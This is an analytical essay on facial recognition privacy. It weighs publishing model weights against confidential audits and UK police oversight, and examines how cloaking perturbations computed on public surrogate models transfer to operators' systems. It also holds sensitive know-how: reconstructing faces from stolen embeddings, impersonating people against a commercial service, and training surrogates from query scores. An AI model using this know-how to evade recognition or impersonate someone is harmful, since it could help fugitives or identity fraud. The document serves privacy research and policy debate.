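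The remaining objection is that published weights could help someone turn a stolen gallery of embeddings back into faces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed recognisable faces from embeddings, which are lists of numbers, in *DiffMI*. Their software uses an image generator that turns random noise into pictures of invented people. It generates 1,000 pictures and picks the three whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then adjusts the noise behind each of the three in turn, until a generated face scores about 0.98 or 0.99 against the stolen embedding or the software reaches its step limit. With the weights, this is much the same calculation as cloaking, except that the gradient is used to raise the score instead of lowering it.

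Wang and colleagues attacked four published recognition models, two of them designed to resist this kind of reconstruction. They checked whether each of the four models matched the generated faces to other photographs of the same people. The average success rate was between 75% and 95%, depending on the model attacked. These averages include the attacked model, on which the attack succeeds most easily. Without it, the range on one of the two photo collections is 66% to 93%, calculated here from the published results. Ten human participants also had to choose which of three people a reconstruction showed, and they were right about 80% of the time.

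The attacker needs the stolen embedding in every case. If the attacker also has the model's weights, the software takes about one and a half to four and a half minutes per face. Without the weights, the software does slightly worse and needs a system that will score submitted pictures against the stolen embedding. In one such test, 40% of the people became recognisable after 20,000 queries each.

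A thief who stole a gallery but had no access to the model could use neither version. Publishing the model would remove that obstacle, though the obstacle doesn't exist if the operator already uses a public model. The harm also depends on what else the thief has taken. The Police National Database contains custody photographs, so someone who stole its contents would not need to reconstruct faces. Publication would do more harm to people enrolled with a company that deletes their photographs and keeps only the embeddings.

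### Confidential inspection with public results

A company can let auditors study a model closely without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe an online interface through which auditors can run any calculation on the model, including gradients, but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, both common in financial auditing, would add legal protection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses proposals to match the depth of access to the level of risk, from sampled queries to checking the weights inside secure hardware.

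In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site audits for general-purpose AI models but consider them unfeasible for now, and they warn that remote audits are open to theft and tampering. On-site audits should be easier for a face recognition model because it can run on an ordinary computer. But the rules would have to cover what auditors take away, since some of the model's internal calculations would let them reconstruct its weights, and a photograph that fools the model is useful to anyone who wants to evade it.

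The British case shows what can go wrong if the findings are secret too. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the police software in 2024, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

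The best accountability argument for publishing a model is that, if the software had been public, a university could have run the same test and nobody could have kept the result secret. But a legal duty to publish audit results by a fixed date would achieve much the same without releasing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the most advanced AI systems, would give full reports to company boards and in some cases regulators, and allow shortened or redacted versions for everyone else. There is little reason to redact error rates, since the laboratory's published report gives them for each group at five thresholds and reveals nothing about the weights.

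Confidential audits also depend on who does them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust. The ICO has audited five British police forces with their consent. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, these audits consisted of policy reviews, interviews, inspections of records and demonstrations. They showed, for example, that Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database. Such checks would not reveal tampering with a model.

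In November 2026 the British government announced plans for stronger oversight of police facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, a new body would be able to pause deployments, and police would have to show evidence from independent tests that their software is not biased. Neither measure would require anyone to publish a model.

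Independent inspectors with full access to a model and a duty to publish their findings would provide most of the accountability that publishing the model would, and avoid most of the harms. The defender would still have no weights from which to compute a cloak. The better such inspections work, the weaker the accountability case for publishing models becomes, so tool makers can't count on campaigns for accountable face recognition to give them white-box access.

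### The fugitive and the wrongly matched person

The conflict looks sharpest for a police system that has to find a fugitive who is trying to evade it and also let a wrongly matched person challenge the result. Publishing the weights would give both people access to them, even though the two need different things.

A wrongly matched person needs to know which picture the police searched, which people the software returned, their match scores, the threshold used, and what officers did next. They also need the error rates of the version the police used. The model's weights contain none of this, and the police often lack good records of it too. According to Biometric Update, a police inspectorate's report in November 2026 found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match does not legally count as evidence of identification, but about a third of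 officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says people could become suspects without any record of why, and cites the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours.

The weights also don't show how well a system works on the street. Essex Police's live system correctly identified 89% of people in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, but 50.7% at the force's usual threshold in a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the Cambridge researchers found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others, while the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between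 ethnic groups. A defendant would learn more from tests under the conditions of the actual search than from the weights.

The weights are very useful to a fugitive who wants to know how to change their appearance. The fugitive usually can't edit the pictures, because the police took the custody photograph and the new image often comes from a security or doorbell camera. They would have to wear something, such as the stickers or patterned glasses that Tong and colleagues simulated.

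The police can therefore keep the weights secret and still give the wrongly matched person the records of the search. If the dispute is about the software, a court can let a defence expert run it under a confidentiality order. This is fair to both people, provided the police keep the records and the court makes the order.

Accountability does not help a protester whom the system identifies correctly. A lower error rate makes that person easier to find, and a complete record of the search only confirms that the match was right. Published weights might help protesters evade recognition for a while, but Albert and colleagues describe how a government could respond by strengthening its models and then turning to other methods, such as recognising people by their walk. They suggest that vendors should refuse to strengthen systems for customers who would use them against peaceful protesters.

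Legal limits on searches, and deleting pictures that the police have no right to keep, would protect people in police databases more dependably than publishing a model's weights. Big Brother Watch says that British police search millions of custody images they hold unlawfully. An auditor who confirmed this could press the police to delete the images. Until the police did so, searches could still identify the people in them, who would not have the weights they need to compute a reliable disguise.

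## How often operators use public pretrained models

If an operator downloaded its model from a public website, a defender could get the same model without a leak, a phone app or a court order. *Invisible Mask* argues that developers who add face recognition to a product typically have neither a large collection of labelled faces nor a background in deep learning, so they use a well-known pretrained model or buy one. The paper therefore assumes that an outsider can build an exact copy of the model. It presents the use of pretrained or purchased models as common practice but cites no survey of developers.

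Downloading a model leaves the defender more exposed than buying one, though the argument treats them alike. Anyone can get a model from a public site, but a purchased model may be available only to customers, even if hundreds of other companies use it.

### Few suppliers, closed models

*Do Not Return Similarity*, the 2019 paper on reconstructing faces from similarity scores, gives an estimate that over 80% of mainstream face recognition systems came from ten companies, including the Chinese firms SenseTime and Megvii. The estimate is seven years old and comes from the researchers' conversations with face recognition engineers. Zhe Zhou of Fudan University worked on both papers, so they are not independent support for the same view.

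Even if the figure is right, it is of limited help to a defender. If the ten companies had equal shares and sold one model each, one company's model would prepare a defender for only 8% of systems, and preparing for 80% would take all ten. Vendors also have several versions in use at once. The British police database, for example, ran outdated Cognitec software.

*Do Not Return Similarity* suggests getting a common product's weights by buying or downloading the same software as the operator and extracting the model. This is laborious, but one person has to do it only once for each product. It can work for software on general sale, subject to the difficulties described earlier for phone apps. It fails if the vendor sells only to police forces or keeps the model on its own servers. The paper acknowledges that some systems use an online model, mainly to protect the developer's intellectual property.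 Others rent a public service such as Clarifai, which an outsider can recognise from its server addresses. The outsider can then use the same service, but gets only black-box access.

Wenger and colleagues report that many operators, including large companies and government agencies, also buy or license an embedding model rather than train one, because training an accurate model takes millions of labelled pictures and a lot of computing power. This is compatible with their review's doubts about white-box access, since a licence lets the customer use the model without making it available to the public.

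### What anyone can download

The best-known public models come from InsightFace, a project that distributes ArcFace models in packages with a face detector and an aligner. A defender who downloads a package therefore gets the embedding model and much of the rest of the pipeline. The table describes two packages listed in Read the Docs' *InsightFace* and two alternatives.

| Model | What the download contains | Licence for the weights |
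|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 50-layer embedding model, detector, aligner, age and gender estimates (326 MB) | Non-commercial research; commercial licence for sale |
| antelopev2 | 100-layer embedding model and the same other parts (407 MB) | Non-commercial research; commercial licence for sale |
| SFace | Embedding model, available with a separate small detector | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
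| LVFace | Embedding models | Unclear |

The licence for SFace comes from *face detect gguf*, a page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The licence for LVFace is unclear. Mowshon points out in *lvface weights* that LVFace's publishers label the collection with the permissive MIT licence but write elsewhere that the models are for non-commercial research only.

Other organisations redistribute similar models. OpenVINO, a software toolkit for running neural networks, includes *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx*, a 100-layer ArcFace model with about 65 million weights. It classifies 99.68% of pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard and fairly easy test. AdaFace, a 2022 design that takes picture quality into account during training, also has public weights. An operator that says it uses FaceNet has not identified one set of weights, because Google's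 researchers published the design and other people trained the versions now in circulation.

In 2015 public models were at a clear disadvantage. TNW (2015) quoted the developers of OpenFace, an early free program, as saying that their training data was orders of magnitude smaller than what private companies had. Developers can now download much larger collections, such as Glint360K, which contains pictures of roughly 360,000 people and which InsightFace used to train antelopev2. The larger collections make the free models better, but they also weaken part of the argument in *Invisible Mask*, because a developer who can download the training pictures no longer has to use someone else's weights for lack of data.

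In their paper on *MASQUE*, a tool that adds protective digital make-up to photographs, Kwon and Zhang (2025) write that an operator can easily obtain a well-trained model as open-source software or through a commercial service. They test the tool in a black-box setting because, they write, the defender usually doesn't know exactly which model the operator has chosen.

### What the licences reveal about use

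No one seems to have published a count of how many operators run each public model. The models' terms of use offer some indirect evidence.

According to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, anyone may use the project's code commercially, but the pretrained models are free only for non-commercial academic research. A company that wants to put buffalo_l or antelopev2 in a product has to buy a licence, which covers the packages from the open-source project, according to InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing*. A paying customer can therefore be running weights that any researcher can download, and the sale of these licences suggests that some companies are. Neither page gives the number of customers.

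InsightFace also sells closed models that it describes as more accurate. It writes in its guide for business customers that the parts of its software that companies deploy almost always require a commercial agreement, and it lists its most accurate recognition models among the parts that need a separate licence. InsightFace has a commercial interest in saying this. *Do Not Return Similarity*, by contrast, argued in 2019 that open-source models were already accurate enough. Both can be right, because a door lock that only has to recognise six people needs much less accuracy than a national police search.

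Some developers take the licences seriously. In *Face recognition without using Insightface models?*, a thread on the chip maker Hailo's forum, a user named M_S asked for a model that could be used in a commercial product. Someone recommended two ArcFace models from Hailo's collection, but M_S answered that their licence appeared to rule out commercial use.

Some operators may break a public model's licence without noticing. InsightFace's software can download buffalo_l automatically, so a developer who installs the freely licensed code may also receive restricted weights. Hugging Face's *UniFace model weights* states that the restriction covers these automatic downloads. The licence is therefore weak evidence that a company does not use a public model.

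The same terms apply to defenders. A university group that studies cloaking with buffalo_l is doing academic research, but a charity that uses it to build a tool for the public might not be, even if the tool is free. The charity would be wise to ask for permission or use SFace.

### Products that name their model

The clearest cases are programs that people run on their own computers. Immich is a photo library that groups pictures by person and lets the owner name each person. Immich's *Facial Recognition*, its page of downloadable models, identifies the files as InsightFace's buffalo_l detection and recognition models. A copy of the project's documentation hosted by SudoVanilla lists four InsightFace packages and notes that the developers received permission to use them. Someone trying to avoid recognition by a particular Immich library can therefore obtain all the likely models, though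 they may not know which of the four the owner selected.

Frigate, a program for home security cameras, is closer to surveillance, since it can recognise visitors who never agreed to it. Frigate's *Face Recognition* offers the owner a small FaceNet model or a large ArcFace one. Those names don't identify exact weights, but the software runs on the owner's computer, so a defender can install it and look at the files. The detector is less predictable because Frigate uses a separate lightweight face detector unless the owner's general object detector can already find faces. Two households with the same recognition model may therefore crop a visitor's face differently. In the tests by Croft and colleagues, such a mismatch sharply reduced the protection from some cloaks.

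Among businesses, the small vendor SecureGate is unusually open about its model. Its developer documentation, *Face Recognition*, names the exact model file (glintr100 from the antelopev2 package), the aligned crop size (112 by 112 pixels) and the default match threshold (0.6), which a customer can change for each search. A defender who read this page would have the weights, along with part of the preparation and a likely threshold, which are nearly everything that white-box access usually leaves out. SecureGate encrypts its customers' stored embeddings with separate keys, but a defender doesn't need those embeddings and can use the embedding of their own photograph instead.

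SecureGate lists the model's licence as MIT, which conflicts with InsightFace's terms for pretrained weights. The company may have made a mistake, or it may have a separate agreement. The documentation is evidence of what a small vendor offers, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses the product to search for people or how many faces the model scans.

An individual can also build a face search engine with a public pretrained model. Hugging Face's *Face Intel* describes a free program that its developer presents as an alternative to PimEyes. It uses InsightFace's ArcFace model to search named photographs. Unlike PimEyes, the program doesn't come with a large collection of photographs, so the user has to supply them.

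### Clearview's open-source beginnings

Clearview is the most interesting test of the argument because its founder, Hoan Ton-That, resembled the developer described in *Invisible Mask*. Before Clearview, he had made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. In a talk at UVA Law, the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book about the company, said that Ton-That's move from such apps to Clearview "speaks to the power of open-source technology". In the Fresh Air interview *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, she explained that recognition algorithms had become easier to develop because the open-source community had shared them online.

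Neither account names the code Clearview used or says the company kept anyone's pretrained weights. Open-source code can include the weights, or it can contain only a network design and training instructions. A Daily Maverick essay recommending Hill's book says the founders started with open-source tools and later greatly improved their algorithm.

By 2022 Clearview was training its own models. Biometric Update's *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets US notice* reports that the company had 70 million training images and that Ton-That hoped to reach 200 million or a billion. Its software collects pictures from the internet, groups those that seem to show the same person and trains a model on them. The improved model then finds more difficult pictures, such as blurred faces or unusual angles, for the next round. Terence Liu, the vice president of research,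 estimated that a large training run took a week or more on cheaper rented computers.

The company began with public tools and an inexperienced founder, but it did not stay dependent on public weights. The photographs it had copied for its search gallery also gave it the training data it needed. Any operator that builds a large gallery from the internet is in a similar position, and many cloaking tools are meant to defeat such operators.

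### Four grades of closeness to a public model

An operator can run public weights unchanged, fine-tune them (train them further) on its own pictures, train private weights for a public design, or keep both the design and the weights private. Only the first option gives the defender white-box access from a download alone. In the others, the public model is a surrogate, and the defender depends on results from it transferring to the operator's model.

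| What the operator runs | Known cases | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Identical public weights | Immich, SecureGate, Face Intel; probably Frigate | How many people use them, and on whom |
| Fine-tuned public weights | None of the operators named here describes doing this | Companies have little reason to disclose it |
| Public design, private weights | Perhaps Clearview; Meta's unreleased NameTag | Whether the design was changed |
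| Private design and weights | Perhaps Cognitec and other police suppliers | Secrecy does not prove independent development |

Fine-tuning may well be common. It needs far fewer images than training from scratch, so it suits a company with some photographs from its own cameras but not millions. Tong and colleagues built all five of their test systems this way. A company that fine-tuned a research-only model without a licence would have a strong reason not to disclose it, and one that did so lawfully might still want customers to think the technology was its own.

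Outsiders can't easily tell the last two grades apart. Clearview's training on its own pictures is well documented, but its network design is not. Meta's embedding model resembled published designs, though no working service used it. Police suppliers generally sell their models as proprietary, but this shows only that they don't publish the weights, and a supplier could still have started from a public model years ago.

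The size of an operator's gallery gives some indication of how accurate a model it needs. Suppose a model wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million (an invented rate). In a home library with 5,000 faces, about one search in 200 would then produce a false match. A search of the 30 billion pictures that Hill attributed to Clearview in 2023 would produce about 30,000. A free model can be good enough for the home library, while a company with billions of pictures has good reason to buy or train a better one. It is therefore most plausible that hobbyists and small businesses use public weights, and least plausible that the largest face search companies do.

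A defender who can query the system can compare its scores with those of every plausible public model, using the method described earlier for leaked files. Near-identical scores would point to unchanged public weights. Scores that are less close but still unusually similar might indicate fine-tuning, or only a different detector. If only the police can search the system, the defender would need the police or the supplier to disclose which model it uses.

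## How well a public model stands in for an unknown one

A defender who can't find out which model an operator runs can still compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers. Most tool makers already work this way. Zhang and colleagues survey 43 privacy filters and classify 37 as relying on surrogate models alone and six as needing white-box access. A few of the 43 target AI systems that interpret pictures in general, not face recognition. The practical question is therefore how much protection a defender loses by using the wrong model.

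### Borrowing another model's gradient

The defender runs the photograph x through the surrogate h, computes the gradient of cos(h(x + d), h(x)) and changes the pixels step by step, as before. The operator's model f plays no part until the operator searches for the finished picture. The cloak works only if the changes that lower the score on h also lower it on f.

In the earlier example, two photographs of someone scored 0.75 on the operator's model, and a perturbation computed with the weights lowered the score to 0.25. Suppose for simplicity that the score is linear, so that a perturbation d changes it by w · d, where w is the gradient of the operator's model. Suppose also that the defender may choose any d of length r. The best choice points directly against w and lowers the score by r‖w‖, which is 0.50 here. A defender with only a surrogate has to point d against the surrogate's gradient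 v, and the drop becomes

r ‖w‖ cos(v, w).

If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, the score drops by 0.40 instead of 0.50 and ends at 0.35. That is above the operator's threshold of 0.30, so the system still finds the person.

A perturbation 12.5% larger would bring the score down to the threshold, since 1.125 × 0.40 = 0.45. With a cosine of 0.3, the perturbation would have to be three times its original size. A poor surrogate therefore requires a more visible change to the picture, and the defender doesn't know how large the change must be, because calculating the cosine requires the operator's gradient.

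Even a low cosine is much better than chance. A random pattern is about 194 times weaker than a computed one and would lower the score by less than 0.003.

Most tools instead limit how far each pixel value can move. Each value then moves by the full allowed amount, so the surrogate only has to get the direction right. If it does so for the pixel values that carry 90% of the operator's total gradient, it achieves 80% of the possible drop, because the wrong 10% cancels an equal share of the gain. Real models also aren't linear over changes this large, so the two gradients may agree at the first step and disagree by the twentieth.

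### Using several surrogates at once

A defender can compute one perturbation on several public models together, which researchers call an ensemble. With surrogates f₁ to fₙ, the problem becomes

minimise Σₖ aₖ cos( fₖ(x + d), fₖ(x) ), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i.

The weights aₖ are positive, add up to 1 and set how much each surrogate counts. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the surrogates' gradients with the same weights. Components that the gradients share therefore add up, while those specific to one model partly cancel.

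Suppose that each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the operator's, that all the gradients have the same length, and that the surrogates' errors are unrelated. The average of two surrogate gradients then has a cosine of about 0.88 with the operator's, and the average of three about 0.92. In the linear example, the score falls to 0.35 with one surrogate, 0.31 with two and 0.29 with three, which is just below the threshold. The gain is smaller if the surrogates share errors, as they may if their developers trained them on the same pictures, and there is no gain from using two copies of one model.

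The software can lower the sum by doing very well on an easy model and badly on a hard one. Scores of 0.10 and 0.48 have the same sum as 0.29 and 0.29, but only the second pair is below a threshold of 0.30 on both models. A defender who cares most about the hardest model can minimise the highest score instead of the sum.

Varying a single surrogate takes less computation. *OPOM* (2022), by Zhong and Deng, describes a tool that computes one mask per person and adds it to all of that person's photographs. In one version, the software switches off random parts of the surrogate at every step, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. It then combines each new gradient with the earlier ones. On the model that resisted the masks most, this raised the share of celebrity photographs that were protected from 44.9% to 53.9%.

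### Why separately trained models might agree

Developers train their models on different pictures and with different designs, so it isn't obvious that a perturbation made on one model should transfer to another. One possible reason it does is that the models end up arranging faces in much the same way.

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, compared ten public models that differed in training pictures, architecture or training method. Embeddings from two models are not directly comparable, so they ran both models on 11,856 pictures and calculated the rotation that best matched one set of embeddings to the other. They then tested pairs of pictures, taking each picture's embedding from a different model. The ten models accepted an average of 96% of same-person pairs when each was used alone, at a threshold that let through 1% of different-person pairs.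 Across two models, the average was 91% after a rotation and 95% after a more general linear conversion.

A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, and therefore their cosine similarity. If an operator's model were an exact rotation of a public one for every possible picture, both would give the same scores and the same gradients, so the defender would lose nothing by using the public model.

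Newer models show the same pattern. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) matched embeddings from an ArcFace model against embeddings from an AdaFace model trained on a different collection. The right person came first 0.20% of the time without any conversion, and 99.62% of the time after a rotation. In a stricter test on another set of photographs, with a threshold that let through 1% of false pairs, the rotated embeddings matched in only 68% of true pairs.

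Both studies used ordinary photographs, but two models' scores can match on all of those and still differ on cloaked ones. Suppose one model's score is p and another's is p + 5q, where q measures some faint pattern that is almost always zero in real photographs. The two scores then match on real photographs, but the cosine between their gradients is only about 0.20. A perturbation consists largely of faint patterns that cameras don't produce, so it may change q. The models' shared arrangement of faces makes transfer plausible, but measuring it requires tests on altered pictures.

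### Early tests on commercial services

In 2020, Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users in every test against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They trained the services on cloaked photographs and then searched with clean ones. *Face-Off* (2021), by Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, also deceived services from these three companies, although the researchers could not see inside the models. These results describe the services as they were then, and Fawkes later lost much of its effect.

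A year later, *OPOM* reported a more mixed result. Zhong and Deng compared photographs of 50 people using services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. Masks computed on a single model did poorly if it was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about half a million pictures. Zhong and Deng attribute this to the far larger collections used to train commercial services. Masks computed with models trained on three collections, two of them much larger, lowered the average similarity considerably. But the average doesn't show how many of the 50 people had scores below a match threshold.

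### A comparison across six models

Tests on downloadable models give more detail, because researchers can run thousands of searches and see which model each cloak defeats. The most recent large comparison is in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool called FaceCloak. Like OPOM, FaceCloak makes one mask per person. It needs only one photograph, from which an image generator produces eight more pictures of that person to use in computing the mask.

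The table shows how often the closest match in the gallery was a different person when each tool used an ArcFace surrogate. The photographs are of 500 celebrities, and the gallery also holds 13,233 pictures of other people. The OPOM and AdvCloak figures come from *AdvCloak* (2023), in which Liu, Zhong and colleagues reran OPOM and compared it with their own tool, which uses a trained network to produce the masks.

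| Target model | OPOM | AdvCloak | FaceCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 68.5% | 68.5% | 82.2% |
| CosFace | 55.0% | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| SFace | 63.0% | 65.3% | 78.9% |
| MobileNet | 56.4% | 72.3% | 86.7% |
| SENet | 61.7% | 67.8% | 79.5% |
| Inception-ResNet | 43.3% | 62.9% | 85.1% |
| Average | 58.0% | 66.4% | 80.9% |

For OPOM, the ArcFace target in the first row is a different network from the ArcFace surrogate, so the result does not come from white-box access. ArcFace is a training method that many models share, and Zhong and Deng state that all six of their targets differ from the surrogates.

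Yahn and colleagues do not say whether their ArcFace surrogate and target are the same model, but their results suggest they are not. FaceCloak scored 82.2% on the ArcFace target with the ArcFace surrogate and almost 79% with either of two others, a smaller gap than one would expect between white-box access and transfer. The answer makes little difference to the averages, because removing the ArcFace row lowers OPOM's only to 55.9% and FaceCloak's only to 80.6%.

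The table is less reliable as a ranking of tools. Liu and colleagues limited all their masks to the same overall size, but Yahn and colleagues compared those older results with masks made under a different limit. FaceCloak can change most pixel values by up to 8 levels of brightness and some, especially around the eyes, nose and mouth, by up to 32. On a second set of photographs, the larger changes to those features alone raised its average from 76.6% to 85.8%. But FaceCloak's test was also harder, because the gallery contained all the person's other test photographs, whereas Zhong and Deng's procedure, which Liu and colleagues followed, includes only one at a time. The last row may also combine results from two networks, since Yahn and colleagues call their own model IR50 and list the older Inception-ResNet results under that name.

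Transfer is harder for these masks than for most cloaks because they have to work on new photographs of the person as well as on an unknown model. In Zhong and Deng's tests, tools that compute a new perturbation for every picture did better, so the 58.0% is not an upper limit on transfer in general.

### The average and the worst model

OPOM's average is 58.0%, but its results range from 43.3% to 68.5%. Someone who relied on the average would be identified more often than not by the Inception-ResNet model. The worst result can also improve much more than the average. AdvCloak's average is about 8 percentage points higher than OPOM's, but its lowest result is 18 points higher.

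A person whose photograph might turn up in searches by several operators has to evade all their models. With OPOM, at most 43.3% of the photographs evaded all six models, because only that share evaded the hardest one. If success on each model were independent, only about 4% would have evaded all six. The true figure is probably between these two, since a photograph that evades one model is more likely to evade another. For FaceCloak, the same calculation gives a range of 28% to 73%.

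All these figures count only the closest entry in the gallery. If an investigator looks at the five closest, OPOM's average falls to 47.0% and its worst result to 31.7%, while FaceCloak's average falls to 75.3%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future tests of protective tools include switching to a different recognition model. A tool maker who does this should publish the lowest result along with the average, because users can't choose which model others use to search for them.

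### Painted faces

The gap between the average and worst results was even wider when researchers painted real faces. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for simple patterns of stripes or chevrons that would hinder recognition of anyone who wore them.

The researchers computed patterns on each of four models and tested them on all four, first by laying them over photographs on a computer. With chevrons in unrestricted colours, three of the four models made more mistakes on a pattern computed for another model than on the one computed for them. As with some of the cloaks discussed earlier, the white-box result was not a true best case, because the search had missed better patterns.

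The researchers then painted 20 volunteers and photographed them in good light, with and without the patterns. The table shows how often the models recognised two pictures as the same person.

| Face paint | Average of ten models | Most affected model | Least affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Best computed pattern | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

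The computed pattern clearly worked better than random paint, and it transferred very well to one FaceNet model, but an 18-layer ResNet model still recognised the volunteers 97.2% of the time. TransFace, the model the researchers used to compute the pattern, recognised the volunteers 90.7% of the time, so even someone with the weights of the operator's model would have had little protection from this pattern.

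The face paint had worked much better in simulation than it did on real faces. When an image generator added the same pattern to existing photographs, average recognition fell to 26.2%, and the 18-layer model recognised only 16.8% of the pairs. The paint lost more of its effect in the move from computer to real face than in the move from one model to another.

Several volunteers also reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, which suggests some transfer to a commercial model. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think the phones probably use strict thresholds. A camera system with a lower threshold might have recognised the same faces.

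### Escaping a match and impersonating someone

Results for dodging, where the defender only wants to avoid a match, do not carry over to impersonation. To dodge, the embedding has to move away from the person's stored one, and in a 512-dimensional space it can do so in many directions. If it moves in a somewhat different direction in the operator's model than in the surrogate, the person may still avoid a match. An impersonator has to get close to one particular embedding, so the same difference could make the attempt fail.

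Some tools combine the two. Fawkes shifts the user's embedding towards a chosen stranger's, but it succeeds whenever the system fails to recognise the user, even if it doesn't identify them as the stranger.

How well a model resists impersonation may reveal little about how well it resists dodging. Yahn and colleagues also compared 19 methods for making a person's photograph match a randomly chosen other person. Of the four target models, FaceNet was the hardest to fool for all 19 methods. FaceCloak, for example, succeeded 65.5% of the time on FaceNet and 97.5% on MobileFace. In the face-paint tests, which measured dodging, the two FaceNet models were the easiest to fool. The two sets of tests used different networks and alterations, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a defender should not choose a tool for dodging based on its impersonation results.

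In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) measured how much a few scores from a commercial service improve an impersonation attack built on a surrogate model. They generated synthetic faces that differ visibly from a target person, for instance in apparent gender, but that Amazon's face comparison service accepts as that person. With the surrogate alone, they succeeded between 22.2% and 62.8% of the time at the service's default threshold, depending on the kind of face they generated. When they also used the scores from a single batch of 100 comparisons per target, they succeeded between 92.0% and 99.2% of the time.

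The scores from the batch show roughly where the service places the target relative to a fixed set of reference faces, and the surrogate can use that information. This depends on different models arranging faces similarly, as the rotation studies found.

The paper describes the batch as a single query, but the researchers first had to obtain scores for the reference faces against one another. This takes thousands of comparisons, though only once per service. At the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, success fell to between 8.6% and 41.0%, even with the scores.

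### Training a closer surrogate

For dodging, the simplest use of queries is to choose among surrogates. A defender computes one cloak on each of ten public models, submits each cloaked picture to the operator's service with a clean photograph, and keeps the cloak with the lowest similarity score. This takes ten queries, while estimating a single gradient one pixel value at a time takes about 37,632.

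With more queries, the defender can train a better surrogate. They submit pairs of photographs aⱼ and bⱼ, record the service's scores sⱼ and adjust a copy of a public model h to reproduce them:

minimise Σⱼ ( cos(h(aⱼ), h(bⱼ)) − sⱼ )².

Here the defender adjusts the weights of h, not the pictures. If the service reports a confidence percentage, the defender must first convert it to an approximate cosine. The trained copy then replaces the original surrogate in the ordinary calculation.

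It makes sense to start from a public model. Each comparison returns a single number, and a large ArcFace model has about 65 million weights, so a few thousand scores could not determine them all from scratch, but they could correct a model that already recognises faces well. Good models already agree on most ordinary pairs of photographs, and a copy that matches the service's scores on those can still have different gradients. Pairs that include cloaked pictures are more informative because they test the kind of change the defender intends to make.

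An operator can make this harder. Kim and colleagues suggest returning only a yes or no, or adding random noise to the scores, although the noise may make the service less accurate for its customers. The operator can also limit the number of queries or close accounts with unusual activity.

A secret search service such as Clearview's may not accept queries from the public. The defender could test cloaks on Amazon's service instead, but Amazon's model would be another surrogate, and the defender could not tell how similar it was to Clearview's. If a face search site accepts pictures from the public, anyone who tests a cloak on their own face gives the site new photographs of themselves, perhaps including the uncloaked ones they wanted to keep from it.

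### How much the weights still add

Whether transfer makes white-box access unnecessary depends on what the defender needs. Public models are enough to make mass searches less reliable. If many people used a tool that defeated even 58% of searches, the operator would fail to identify a large share of those people, and no one would need a leak or a court order to get the operator's model.

One person hiding from one operator needs a much higher success rate, because a single match may be enough to identify them. Suppose they post ten photographs and each has an 81% chance of escaping a match, close to FaceCloak's average. If the chances are independent, all ten escape 12% of the time. If each photograph has a 99% chance, the average that Tong and colleagues measured with full access, all ten escape 90% of the time. Results for photographs of the same person are probably correlated to some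 extent, which would narrow the gap.

A defender who has the weights of the operator's model, and a good guess at how the operator prepares pictures, can also test the cloaked photograph on that model before posting it. In the linear example, they would see the score of 0.35 and could strengthen the perturbation or decide not to post the picture. A surrogate can't provide this check, because it may give the same photograph a score of 0.25 even when the operator's model would still find a match.

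The check requires query access but not gradients. A defender worried about a service anyone can use may therefore manage quite well with public models and a modest number of queries. Against a closed police search, the defender has only the surrogate and may not find out that the cloak has failed until the police have identified them.

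## Why access today may not protect photographs tomorrow

A defender who has the weights of the operator's current model may still lose protection, because the operator may replace that model. Someone who posts a cloaked photograph can't alter the copy that a face search company has already made. The company can keep that copy for decades and search it with any later model. This objection applies whether the weights came from a leak, a regulator or a public website, since none of these gives the defender the operator's future models.

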